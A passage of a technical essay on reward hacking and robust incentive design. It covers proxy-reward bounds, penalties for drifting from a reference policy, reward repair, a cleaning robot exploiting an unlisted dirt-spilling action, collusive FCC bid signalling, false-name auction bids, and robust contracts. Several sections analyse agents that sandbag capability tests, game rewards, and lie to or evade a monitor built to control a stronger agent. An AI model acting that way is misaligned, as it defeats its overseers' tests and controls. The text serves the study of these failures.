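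The paper presents its result as following from four axioms that no alignment researcher should be able to deny. The axioms are that quality has several dimensions, the evaluation captures fewer dimensions than matter, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's resources are finite. The proof generalises the example. Unmeasured qualities get the smallest weight in the agent's objective relative to their weight in the designer's, so the agent shifts effort away from them.

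The four axioms aren't enough for this conclusion. Suppose a grader gives the robot a single number, the true combined value of the vacuuming and the watering. One number for two qualities satisfies the axiom about evaluation, yet a robot that maximises it spends 5 minutes on each. The paper's reply is that such an overall score controls the agent in only one direction and leaves all others free. But if the designer's own objective increases in that direction, the designer doesn't need to control the others. The true reward of an MDP is also a single number. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the evaluation measures some qualities separately and gives no reward for the rest, and this omission causes the distortion. Real overall graders and automatic checkers make different kinds of errors, but the harm from those errors depends on what they are rather than on how many numbers the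 grader reports.

The proof also assumes that effort on one quality does not help the others. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes that multitask models can include complementary tasks, where effort on one task makes effort on another easier. Suppose the robot can vacuum only floor that it has already tidied, so the amount it cleans depends on the smaller of the times it spends on vacuuming and tidying. The sensor measures only the cleaned floor. If the designer also cares a little about tidiness for its own sake, the best division is still 5 minutes each, and a robot that maximizes only the sensor reading chooses it too. The distortion disappears here because tidying sets a sharp limit on vacuuming. With a more gradual limit, some distortion would usually remain, but it could be small.

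Reward hacking is therefore "inevitable" only in a weak sense. If an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among separate qualities, and the reward omits one that matters, the agent will give that quality less effort than the designer wants. The theorem doesn't quantify this shortfall, and a shortfall of any size counts as reward hacking.

The paper also argues that the problem grows without limit as agents get more tools, because every pair of tools can interact in ways that somebody has to evaluate. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 100 tools form 4,950, so the share of qualities that the evaluation covers may fall towards zero. But that share counts all qualities equally, and if most pairs of tools hardly matter, missing nearly all of them does little harm. The argument holds only if distortion increases with the unmeasured share, which the earlier theorem doesn't prove.

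### Staying close to a reference policy

A designer who can't trust a proxy everywhere may still trust it for familiar behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this idea. The definition starts from a base policy, also called a reference policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits. For example, designers choose average speed as a proxy because, among ordinary human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy's.

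In a traffic simulator, autonomous cars optimised for average speed blocked a highway on-ramp. Highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the problem could not be predicted from the correlation between average speed and the intended outcome in ordinary traffic.

The new definition allows a guarantee that depends on how far a policy moves from the base policy. Suppose the agent can be in four situations:

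| Situation | Base policy's share of time | New policy's share of time | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 47.5% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 25% | 27.5% | 1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 25% | 22.5% | −1 | −1.4 |
| 4 | 25% | 2.5% | −1 | −0.2 |

Under the base policy, the proxy and true rewards both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The new policy raises the average proxy reward to 0.5. A designer who knows the correlation and everything in the table except the last column can work out the smallest possible gain in true reward.

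1. Over the base policy's visits, the true reward equals 0.8 times the proxy plus 0.6 times a remainder that has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the proxy. The 0.6 is √(1 − 0.8²).
2. The new policy raises the average proxy by 0.5, which adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the true reward.
3. The new policy also changes the average of the remainder. The χ² divergence limits this change. It is the average, over the base policy's visits, of the squared relative change in each situation's share. The relative changes are +0.9, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.9, so the divergence is 0.41.
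4. Raising the proxy accounts for 0.5² = 0.25 of this. The remainder can therefore fall by at most √(0.41 − 0.25) = 0.4, which costs 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.
5. The true reward rises by at least 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16.

The true reward in the table is the worst case, and its average under the new policy is exactly 0.16. For a correlation r, a proxy gain g and a divergence χ², the guaranteed gain is

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²),

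with all gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived this bound by finding the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. The earlier bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is slightly looser and guarantees about 0.145 here.

The guarantee fails if the new policy does anything that the base policy never does. Suppose the base policy never enters a fifth situation, where the proxy reward is 10 and the true reward is −1,000. The correlation is still 0.8, but if the new policy enters that situation, the relative change in its share is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing. The guarantee also compares the new policy only with the base policy, and a policy can be better than a poor base policy but still far from the best. Finally, the designer has to know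 how well the proxy correlates with a true reward that nobody has written down.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the theory into a training method that subtracts from the proxy return a penalty for divergence between the two policies. They estimate the divergence with a neural network trained to distinguish the states that one policy visits from those that the other visits. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it usually compares the probabilities of actions instead of the states reached. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can give a general guarantee like theirs.

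They tested the method in five environments. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political damage lockdowns cause, and the glucose proxy gives more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. For the language model, a small reward model is the proxy for a larger one. In the tomato-watering grid, the robot can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true return over five runs.

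| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every task, optimising the proxy alone produced a policy worse than the base policy, while adding the penalty produced a better one. The penalised policies achieved more than 80% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, and about 11% in the pandemic task.

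These figures are for the penalty strength that gave the best true return in each environment. Liu and colleagues object that a designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose it this way. They also found that the penalised policies still took some actions in states where the base policy never took them, because the network that estimates divergence had too little training. This happened less with more training. Their own method, which trains against the worst-case reward, gave better worst-case returns, but it also needs a value for the correlation, which they know of no principled way to choose.

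Another approach compares the agent with the reference policy without requiring it to stay close. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train an agent on the proxy and ask people to compare its runs with the reference policy's. A program then adds a correction to the reward to fit their answers, mainly by lowering the reward for behaviour they disliked, and the process repeats.

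Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the trained policy is unchanged after a round of repair, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The proof uses regret, the value lost by a run's actions compared with optimal actions. Every run of a policy that is optimal under the repaired reward has zero regret under that reward, so no reference run ranks above it. People have already compared these runs, and the repaired reward is consistent with all their answers, so they never preferred a reference run either. If they judge runs by true regret, the trained policy's true regret is no higher than the reference policy's.

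This proof assumes that people judge regret without error, that they compare every possible pair of runs from the two policies, and that the repaired reward fits all their answers. Under these assumptions, the repaired reward and the true reward are unhackable, but only over a set of two policies, the trained one and the reference.

In the experiments, simulated people made noisy comparisons based on the true reward, which doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. The repaired rewards still produced better policies than the reference policy in all four environments, and better results than penalising divergence. In the glucose task, however, much longer training on the repaired reward eventually lowered the true return. This is consistent with the theorem, because further training can produce a policy that nobody has compared with the reference.

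## How an action missing from the model breaks a proof

The basic cleaning robot can only clean or wait. If it can also empty its dustbin onto the floor, one inequality determines whether the intended policy still has the highest return.

### The test for an added action

Let V(s) be the return of the intended policy from state s, and let a be an action that the agent turns out to have in s. The intended policy stays optimal if, in every state where a is available,

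r(s, a) + γ × (average V of the next state) ≤ V(s).

1. Adding a does not change V, because the intended policy never takes it.
2. An agent that takes a once in s and then goes back to the intended policy gets the left-hand side. If that is more than V(s), the intended policy is no longer optimal from s.
3. Suppose the inequality holds everywhere. Take any policy that uses a, follow it for n steps, and then switch to the intended policy. Replacing the last of those n steps with the intended action can't lower the return. Neither can replacing the step before it, and so on back to the start.
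4. So n steps of deviation never pay, for any n. Because of discounting, whatever happens after a large enough n hardly matters, so deviating forever doesn't pay either.

The original proof established this inequality for every listed action, but not for a, because it includes neither the reward for a nor the states a leads to. The proof is therefore valid whether a is harmless or ruinous. A large margin does not help, because it is only the gap between the intended behaviour and the best listed alternative.

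If the missing action a leads to a state that the model also lacks, V is undefined there. The designer must then decide what the intended policy does in that state before applying the test.

### Spilling dirt

Suppose the robot can spill dirt in a clean room, which earns 0 and makes the room dirty. Under the original reward of 1 for removing dirt, the intended policy is worth 1 in a dirty room and 0 in a clean one. Spilling therefore gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the right-hand side is 0. The test fails by a wide margin. A robot that cleans, spills once and cleans again returns 1.81, and one that cleans and spills in turn forever returns

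1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26.

The intended policy still returns 1.

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, already warn in a footnote that if success means the amount of dirt cleaned up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning. In course slides from the University of Minnesota, a vacuum agent dumps its dirt and sucks it up again. The reward has the same flaw as the one that sent Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle round in circles, which rewarded progress without penalising going back. The flaw was harmless while the robot had no way to make a clean room dirty again.

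The designer could penalize the robot for spilling. The penalty must be at least 0.9, and at exactly 0.9 the cycle ties with the intended policy. Russell and Norvig would rather measure how clean the floor is, although they concede that weighing the dirt is easier. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the room clean, the intended policy returns 10 from either state, since one step of cleaning is enough, and the cycle returns 5.26. Spilling first and then following the intended policy gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is less than 10, so the test holds.

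The second repair also covers messes the designer never imagined. Knocking over a plant pot gives 9 too, for the same reason. The penalty for spilling would cover this only if the designer had thought of it.

### When no added action can win

The repaired reward works because the intended policy earns the highest possible reward, R, at every step. Its return is therefore R/(1 − γ), and no run can return more, whatever the agent does. The left-hand side of the test is at most R + γR/(1 − γ) = R/(1 − γ) = V(s).

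This argument does not depend on a list of actions. However, R must also be the limit for new actions and states, and for the reward the agent actually receives, so the argument does not apply to an agent that can rewrite that reward.

An added action can still let another policy tie with the intended one. If broken china doesn't count as dirt, the robot also earns a return of 10 by spending its time in the clean room smashing vases. Ruling out ties would require the intended policy to be the only way to earn R at every step, which is again a claim about everything the agent can do. Skalse and Abate's reward of 0 for a right action and −1 for any other nearly rules them out, if the grader treats every unfamiliar action as wrong. The grader would still give 0 to an action that looks like the right one but also does something else.

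Few real tasks meet the condition. The most that any added action could gain is R/(1 − γ) − V(s), which is usually well above zero. Under the robot's original reward, this was 10 − 1 = 9, and the spilling cycle gained 4.26 of it.

One reason a robot might prefer an action missing from the model is that it takes less effort. Drake University's *CS143*, a set of course slides, suggests a reward of one point per clean square per step, minus one per move. Over ten steps, a robot that starts on a clean square next to a dirty one moves (1 − 1 = 0), then cleans and earns 2 on each of the remaining nine steps, for a return of 18. A robot that could blow the dirt into the corridor without moving would earn the maximum of 20.

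Interference is another action that the model may leave out. Suppose a dog muddies the clean room on one step in ten, at random. The robot cleans up each time, and its return from a clean room is about 9.08. Locking the dog out raises this to 10, whether or not the owner wants the dog out. Tasks that take many steps to produce a reward, like chess, fall even further short of the condition.

A designer can make the condition hold by capping the reward at a level the intended policy always reaches. But then every other policy that reaches the cap earns the same reward as the intended policy, and a low enough cap makes the reward constant. Where the condition fails, the designer has to rely on weaker guarantees, such as those economists have proved for contracts with workers whose abilities are unknown.

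### Bids that carried messages

Auctioneers have met unlisted actions in practice, with a lot of money at stake. From August 1996 to January 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) simultaneously auctioned 1,479 licences to use radio frequencies in 493 numbered markets. Bidders could see who had bid what after each round, and every licence stayed open until a round passed without a new bid.

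In the usual model of an auction, a bid is only a price. But these bidders typed their bids in whole dollars, and some used the last three digits for market numbers, which barely changed the price in a bid of several hundred thousand dollars.

In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Cramton and Schwartz (1999) reconstruct a contest between US West and McLeod over Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. US West bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid of $287,000 for 35 rounds. McLeod had to bid $345,000 to get Waterloo back. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, US West bid $62,378 for another of McLeod's markets, and McLeod gave Rochester up.

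The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1998) alleges that Mercury PCS reached an outright agreement in this way. Mercury and High Plains Wireless both wanted the licence for Lubbock, Texas. Mercury ended a Lubbock bid with the digits 013, the market number for Amarillo, where High Plains held the high bid. It then bid for Amarillo, ending that bid with 264, Lubbock's number. High Plains stopped bidding for Lubbock, though it would have paid more, and Mercury stopped bidding for Amarillo.

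The cost to the public is hard to estimate. Cramton and Schwartz found that six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly. Those six won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by population, and in two of the three frequency blocks they paid about $2.50 per person covered, against $4.34 for everyone else. Part of that gap comes from Sprint, which didn't signal and paid a lot. Without Sprint, the other non-signallers paid $3.58. On the licences that bidders won by signalling, the estimated loss was only $12 million to $18 million, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. Cramton and Schwartz think this understates the damage, because bidders signalled over the licences they fought for hardest, and because a threat can keep prices down without being carried out. They also warn that their evidence is circumstantial.

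The FCC first tried penalties, fining Mercury $650,000 under a rule against disclosing bidding strategies. RCR Wireless' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine from FCC in Bid-Signaling Case* reports that Mercury called the digits "gamesmanship", and that its side made the fair point that the rule, read literally, would make every public bid an offence. In its settlement with the Justice Department, Mercury promised not to put licence numbers in future bids. The promise was hardly necessary by then, because the FCC had already changed its software to make such bids impossible, according to RCR Wireless' *Carriers Say DOJ Consent Decrees Overpublicized Lawsuit Filings*.

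The new software had bidders choose from a menu of permitted amounts, typically nine, instead of typing in their own. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, compared one auction from before the change with three from after it. In the early auction, 49% of bids were above the required minimum, and in the later ones at most 1.5% were.

The menu stopped bidders from sending messages in the digits of their bids, but they could still threaten a rival by bidding on a licence it held. In a 2006 auction, Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile for Hawaii. T-Mobile immediately placed its only bid of the auction on Columbia, Missouri, which Cavalier had held for over fifty rounds. Cavalier took Columbia back and never bid on Hawaii again.

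In 2008 the FCC went further and hid the bidders' identities. On Bajari and Yeo's strictest definition, the number of retaliatory episodes fell from 38 in the 2006 auction to 17. They caution that the licences and the industry had also changed. A bidder who can't see its rivals can hardly retaliate against one of them on purpose, so some of the 17 episodes are probably coincidences, and presumably some of the 38 are too.

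Both restrictions affect honest bidders. The menu prevents even a bidder who simply wants the licence from roughly doubling its price in a single round. Some companies objected that anonymity hurts small firms, which point to their rivals' bids to reassure lenders. The FCC had chosen an open format partly so that bidders could learn from one another what an unfamiliar technology might be worth.

### One bidder under two names

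The proof that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is truthful assumes that each participant submits one report, but on the internet a participant can register twice. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example with two items. One bidder values each item at 7 and the pair at 14. A rival values the pair at 12 and a single item at 0. If both bid honestly, the first bidder wins both items and pays 12, the value the rival loses by not getting the pair.

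Now the first bidder enters under two names, each offering 7 for a different item. Without the first name, the other names could have had a total value of 12. With it they get 7, the value reported under the second name, so the first name pays the difference of 5. The second name pays 5 by the same calculation, and the bidder gets the same two items for 10 instead of 12.

False names can also give the items to the wrong bidder. *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions* (Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta, 2014) gives an example in which one firm values two broadband licences at $8 billion together but either one alone at only $1 billion. A second firm values either licence, or both, at $4 billion. If both firms bid honestly, the first wins both licences. If the second firm enters under two names and bids $8 billion for a different licence under each, it wins both for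 a total of $2 billion, and the total value falls from $8 billion to $4 billion.

Yokoo and colleagues call an auction false-name-proof if bidding honestly under one name is a dominant strategy even when bidders can use several names. They prove that no such auction always gives the items to the bidders who value them most. Here is the proof with example numbers.

1. Ann wants only the first item and Bob only the second, each at 10. Carl wants only the pair, at 12. An efficient auction gives the items to Ann and Bob.
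2. If Ann's value were just over 2, she would still win, because her value and Bob's 10 would together exceed 12. An honest bidder never pays more than its value, so she would pay about 2 at most. With a value of 10 she can't pay more than that, or she would gain by reporting the lower value. The same goes for Bob.
3. Dora values each item at 10 and the pair at 20, and only Carl bids against her. She could pose as Ann and Bob and pay about 4. If false names are not to pay, her honest price can't be higher than that.
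4. Eve values each item at 5 and the pair at 10. Against Carl, an efficient auction gives her nothing. But if she claims Dora's values, she gets for about 4 a pair worth 10 to her, so honesty isn't dominant.

VCG is safe from false names in some settings, for instance when the items are identical and each extra one is worth no more to a bidder than the last. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* shows that, for items in general, a bidder can profit from false names even if extra items add less and less value for each individual bidder. The auction is protected when extra items add less and less value for a bidder's opponents taken together.

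Otherwise the auctioneer has to accept a weaker guarantee on total value. *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms* (Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves that, under mild conditions, a false-name-proof auction of m items can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible total value. For nine items that limit is a fifth, and the simplest such auction, which sells everything to one bidder as a single bundle, guarantees only a ninth.

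Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta prefer to keep VCG and accept that bidders may use false names. Let α be the largest factor by which the value an item adds can grow when a bidder already holds other items. They prove that if one bidder uses false names, any equilibrium still achieves at least 1/(1 + α) of the best possible total value. This is one half if items never gain value from being together, however many items there are. In the broadband example α is 7, so the guarantee is only one eighth, though the actual outcome achieved half. Keeping VCG seems the better choice when items complement each other only weakly.

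Even a proof that an auction is false-name-proof covers only the extra moves its designer thought of. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) considers bidders who enter under several names and then withdraw some of them after the auctioneer announces the winners and prices. Ensuring that bidders can't gain from this requires a stronger property and a new proof.

### Blocking an action or charging for it

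Menus and identity checks enforce the action list, while fines and penalties built into a reward leave an unlisted action available but make it less worthwhile. Similarly, the robot's designer can either fit a lid that keeps the dustbin shut or subtract at least 0.9 from the reward for every spill.

Enforcement doesn't require calculating returns. If the robot can't spill, it doesn't matter how much reward spilling would have earned or how good the robot is at maximising reward. A penalty, by contrast, only works on an agent that responds to it. A fixed menu of allowed actions also excludes moves that nobody thought of. For example, the FCC's software accepts only the amounts on its menu.

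Blocking one action leaves other ways to reach the same end. With the lid on, a robot rewarded for removing dirt can still knock over plant pots to make more dirt, just as T-Mobile could still threaten Cavalier without using digits. Blocking an action also prevents its legitimate uses, such as emptying the dustbin, which the robot has to do somewhere.

Rewarding the robot for each step the room is clean deals with both the dustbin and the plant pots, but the designer has to be able to measure cleanliness. To penalise a particular action instead, the designer has to detect it. If a camera notices only one spill in ten, the penalty must rise from 0.9 to 9. An artificial agent, unlike Mercury, can't contest a fine or go bankrupt, so a larger penalty seems easy to impose, but it also magnifies the effect of the camera's mistakes. If the camera falsely reports a spill on 2% of the steps that the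 robot spends in a clean room, the false alarms reduce the intended policy's return by 1.62, from 1 to −0.62. Never cleaning returns 0, so the robot leaves the room dirty.

Enforcement suits an agent that can act only through a channel the designer controls, such as a bidding form. Basing reward on outcomes works better for harms that an agent can cause in many ways. Penalising specific actions is the weakest option, because the designer must foresee each action and detect it reliably.

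A proof can also fail when the model lists every command. A robot's motors accept a fixed set of commands, and tipping out the dustbin is a sequence of them. No command is missing, but the designer is wrong about what the commands do. The FCC's case was similar. The list of legal bids included $313,378, but the auction model left out that bid's effect on McLeod.

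## What can be guaranteed when the agent's abilities are unknown

A designer who suspects that the action list is incomplete can still prove some guarantees, but their strength depends on what the designer knows about the missing actions. In the easiest case, the designer can list every action that any agent of this kind might take and only doesn't know which ones this agent can perform. The guarantees are weaker if there may be actions that nobody has described, and weaker still if the people involved have never considered that possibility.

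### Abilities an agent can hide but not fake

Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer knows a finite list of all possible actions. An agent's type consists of the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs about the state of the world, and the quality of the information it will get before it acts. The agent knows its type, but the designer knows only how likely each type is.

A more capable type of agent can pass for a less capable one, but not the reverse. For example, a robot that can climb stairs can fail a stair-climbing test on purpose, which is known as sandbagging, but a robot that can't climb stairs has no way to pass the test. A "report" in this model can be any behaviour that the designer takes into account before deployment, such as a test score.

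After the report, the mechanism recommends an action for each thing the agent might learn and attaches a reward to every action. The agent then gets its information and acts to maximise its own utility plus the reward. A reward of minus infinity means the action is prohibited.

The designer needs both honesty and obedience, and has to check them together. Suppose some robots can clean with bleach as well as water, and the designer always wants water. A robot that can use bleach gets a utility of 6 from using it and 0 from using water. The designer gives every robot a reward of 5 for using water, and deducts 10 for using bleach only if the robot has admitted it can, since the deduction seems pointless for the others. A robot that can use bleach then gets a total of 5 if it is honest and uses water, 5 if it lies and uses water, −4 if it is honest and uses bleach, and 6 if it lies and uses bleach.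 It gains only by both lying and disobeying, and deducting 10 for bleach after either report removes that gain.

Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for this setting. Any outcome that a mechanism produces in equilibrium can also be produced by one in which agents report their types honestly and follow recommendations they are able to follow. As in the standard construction, the new mechanism plays each agent's old strategy for it. The new step is to check that every lie in the new mechanism was already possible in the old one. An agent that can pass for a weaker type could also have sent any message available to that type in the old mechanism. Doing so would not have benefited the agent in the old equilibrium, so lying does not benefit it in the new mechanism.

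### Which behaviour a reward can support

Bergemann and colleagues give two conditions about cycles that determine which behaviour the designer can achieve when rewards depend on the report and the action, but not on the state of the world. The revelation principle leaves this question open.

One condition concerns how the agent uses its information. Suppose the robot will see whether the floor is wet or dry, but the designer can't. The designer wants it to use the brush on a wet floor and the mop on a dry one. On a wet floor, the robot's own utility is 1 for the brush and 4 for the mop. On a dry floor, it is 2 for the brush and 1 for the mop. No pair of rewards for the two tools can get the robot to do what the designer wants in both cases, because the brush's reward would have to exceed the mop's by at least 3 for the wet floor, and the mop's would have to exceed the brush's by at least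 1 for the dry floor.

Swapping the two tools between the two floors reveals the problem without a search for rewards. The swap leaves the robot's total reward unchanged but raises its own utility from 1 + 1 to 4 + 2. The general condition is that no such rotation, over any loop of signals, may raise the agent's total utility. If the robot's utility for the mop on a dry floor were 7, the designer's plan would give a total utility of 8 and the swap 6, and any bonus for the brush between 3 and 5 would work.

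The other condition applies the same test to reports. Each type in a loop claims to be the next, then acts as it likes under the rewards meant for that type, and the total must not rise. The condition covers only claims that agents can actually make, so if no two types can each claim to be the other, there are no loops to check and the condition always holds. The designer can then get honest reports by offering a bonus for passing the harder test, which weaker agents cannot collect.

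That last point changes how to read the paper's own sandbagging example. The right action there is a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and an agent with bias b prefers a number higher by b. The designer can only cap the agent's action. If the designer knew the agent's type, the best cap would be 1 − b, or the agent's own limit if that is lower. Suppose one agent can go up to 0.8 and has a bias of 0.1, while another can go up to 1 and has a bias of 0.4. Their ideal caps are 0.8 and 0.6. The second agent would rather fail the test and get the looser cap, so if the two are equally likely, the designer can do no better than a common cap of about 0.71, and the test doesn't help. When more capable agents are less biased, the ideal caps rise with ability, no agent gains by hiding anything, and testing is as good as knowing the type.

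The bad case arises only if the designer can offer nothing but permissions. If losses are squared distances, the looser cap is worth about 0.099 to the more biased agent. A bonus of 0.1 for passing the harder test would therefore restore both ideal caps, provided the agent values the bonus as assumed in the model.

### A biased monitor and a stronger agent

Bergemann and colleagues also show how a human can get exactly the intended action from a strong agent whose bias the human doesn't know. The right action is again a number θ between 0 and 1. The strong agent, called the actor, will observe θ but prefers θ + b. A weaker system, called the monitor, never observes θ but knows b, perhaps from reading the actor's reasoning. The monitor chooses the actor's reward, but it is also biased and prefers θ + w. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the action it prefers.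 The human knows neither b nor w, only a bound on the size of w.

A monitor that could choose any reward would steer the actor to θ + w. The human therefore offers a menu with one reward schedule for each claim b̂ that the monitor might make about the actor's bias. If |w| < 1/4, the following menu works. The actor may choose only −1, 2, or any number from 0 to 1. Each schedule subtracts 2b̂a from the actor's reward for action a, and adds 1 if a is −1 or 2.

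1. The actor maximises −(a − θ − b)² − 2b̂a. Completing the square gives −(a − θ − (b − b̂))² plus terms that don't depend on a. The actor therefore behaves as if its bias were b − b̂.
2. If the monitor is honest, no bias is left and the actor's target is θ. Hitting it costs nothing. Compared with that, action 2 is worth 1 − (2 − θ)² and action −1 is worth 1 − (1 + θ)², and neither is ever positive. The actor chooses θ.
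3. If the monitor understates the bias by d, the actor's target becomes θ + d. When the target exceeds 1, the bonus makes action 2 better than action 1, and the actor jumps to 2.
4. Consider a monitor with w = 0.1, which would like to leave the actor with a bias of 0.1. If it understates by that amount, it gets its favourite action for 90% of the values of θ. For the rest, the actor chooses 2. The monitor's average loss is 0.09, compared with 0.01 if it is honest.
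5. Smaller lies fail too. Understating by d saves this monitor at most 0.2d on ordinary actions and costs it at least 0.8d through the jumps.
6. Overstating the bias sends the actor to −1 for low values of θ, with the same effect on the monitor. Honesty is the monitor's only best choice, and the actor matches θ.

The more biased the monitor is, the more extreme the actions must be. The human doesn't need to know the direction of the bias, because they can use these actions to punish lies in either direction.

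This is a strong result, but it assumes that the actor has no way round the prohibitions. Suppose the actor's bias is 0.5 and θ is 0.8. If it matches θ, it falls 0.5 short of its favourite action and incurs a charge of 0.8. If it could reach 1.2 without incurring the charge, it would come within 0.1 of that action. In the general model, the designer can prohibit actions only because all of them appear on a known, finite list.

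The human must also know the form of the actor's preferences. If the actor cared twice as much about hitting its target, the bonus of 1 would tempt it only once the target passed 1.25. A monitor with a bias of 0.1 could then choose a schedule that leaves the actor with the same bias, and the actor would never jump.

The threat also increases the human's loss when the monitor makes an honest mistake. If the monitor underestimates the actor's bias by 0.05, the human's average loss is about 0.055. Without the extreme actions, a remaining bias of 0.05 would cause a loss of at most 0.0025.

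### Paying the agent a share of the output

Bergemann and colleagues leave the problem of actions missing from the list to future work, but economists already have a guarantee for it. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) considers a principal who hires an agent, sees the output but not the agent's action, and pays according to the output. The principal knows some of the actions available to the agent and treats any others as possible. Payments can't be negative. The principal judges a contract by its lowest expected profit over all the sets of actions the agent might have.

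Suppose the contract pays the agent a share α of the output. Let U be the most the agent can expect from the known actions, after subtracting the cost of its effort.

1. Whatever the agent does, it expects at least U after effort, since it could have taken a known action instead.
2. Effort never has a negative cost, so the expected payment is also at least U.
3. For every α that the agent receives, the principal keeps 1 − α.
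4. The principal's expected profit is therefore at least U × (1 − α)/α.

In Carroll's example, the agent gets one third of the output and can secure 400 from a known action. The principal keeps twice as much as the agent receives, and so expects at least 800, whatever other actions the agent can take.

A second example, from Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort*, shows how much an unlisted action can reduce the principal's payoff. The known action produces 90 on average and costs the agent 10 in effort. If the agent receives one third of the output, this action gives the agent 30 − 10 = 20 and the principal 60. The principal is guaranteed only 40, and gets barely more than that if the agent also has an effortless action that produces slightly over 60, because the agent prefers it to the known action.

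Other contracts also have guarantees, but usually worse ones. Suppose the known action always produces 90, and the principal pays 30 for any output of at least 60. With the known action, the agent still gets 20 and the principal 60. But an effortless action might produce 60 slightly more than two thirds of the time, and nothing otherwise. The agent would prefer that action, and the principal would get only about 20.

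Carroll proves that no single contract can guarantee the principal more than the best linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output. The idea is easiest to see on a graph of payment against output.

1. An action with uncertain output gives an average output and an average payment. That pair is a point somewhere in the region spanned by the contract's curve.
2. The principal knows only that the average payment is at least U. The worst point that satisfies this lies on the edge of the region.
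3. Draw the straight line that touches the region there and lies on or above the curve everywhere, and use it as a new contract. It pays at least as much for every output, so the agent can secure at least as much as before.
4. Along this line, a higher payment to the agent goes with a higher profit for the principal. The guarantee is therefore at least as good as before.
5. If the line pays something for zero output, remove that fixed amount. The agent's choices don't change, and the principal saves money.

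For the contract that pays 30 for an output of 60 or more, the line runs from zero through a payment of 30 at an output of 60, so it pays half the output. With an expected output of 90 and a cost of 10, the agent can then secure 45 − 10 = 35, and the principal's guarantee rises from 20 to 35. Paying the agent one third of the output raises the guarantee to 40, the most that any single contract can guarantee in this example. In general, the best share for a known action is the square root of the ratio of its cost to its expected output, which here is √(10/90) = 1/3.

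The result still holds if the agent has at most one unlisted action, as long as that action could be anything. It fails if every unlisted action must resemble a known one. Letting the agent choose among several contracts doesn't improve the worst case. Reports were useful in the sandbagging example because weaker agents couldn't pass the harder test, but Carroll's agents take no test. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) argues for linear contracts in a different setting, where the principal knows the average result of each level of effort but not how results vary around it.

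### Drawing the share at random

Carroll suggested that a principal could do better by choosing the contract at random, but left open how best to do so. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proves that whenever the best share is above zero, tossing a coin between it and a slightly smaller share raises the guarantee.

In the example with outputs of 90, suppose the coin selects a share of either one third or 0.3. If the share were fixed at 0.3, the worst unlisted action would be an effortless one that produces about 56.7. If it were fixed at one third, the worst would be an effortless one that produces 60. An agent that has both actions takes the one that produces 60 under either contract, since neither requires effort. The principal therefore gets an output of 60 either way, and keeps 40 of it when the share is one third and 42 when it is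 0.3. The guarantee is the average, 41.

Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) find the best lottery in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*. They prove that a principal can replace each contract in any lottery over finitely many contracts with a linear one without lowering the guarantee, so linear contracts remain best and only the share is random. In the example, the best lottery draws shares between 0 and about 43%, with larger shares somewhat more likely, and guarantees about 51 instead of 40. In other cases, the improvement can be arbitrarily large.

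The lottery improves the guarantee if the agent's set of actions is already fixed when the principal draws the share. If the worst set of actions can depend on the share drawn, the guarantee is the same as Carroll's. Physical limits on what a robot can do would normally fix its set of actions before the draw, but the set might still change if an agent keeps searching for new abilities after it learns its reward.

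### What the bound leaves open

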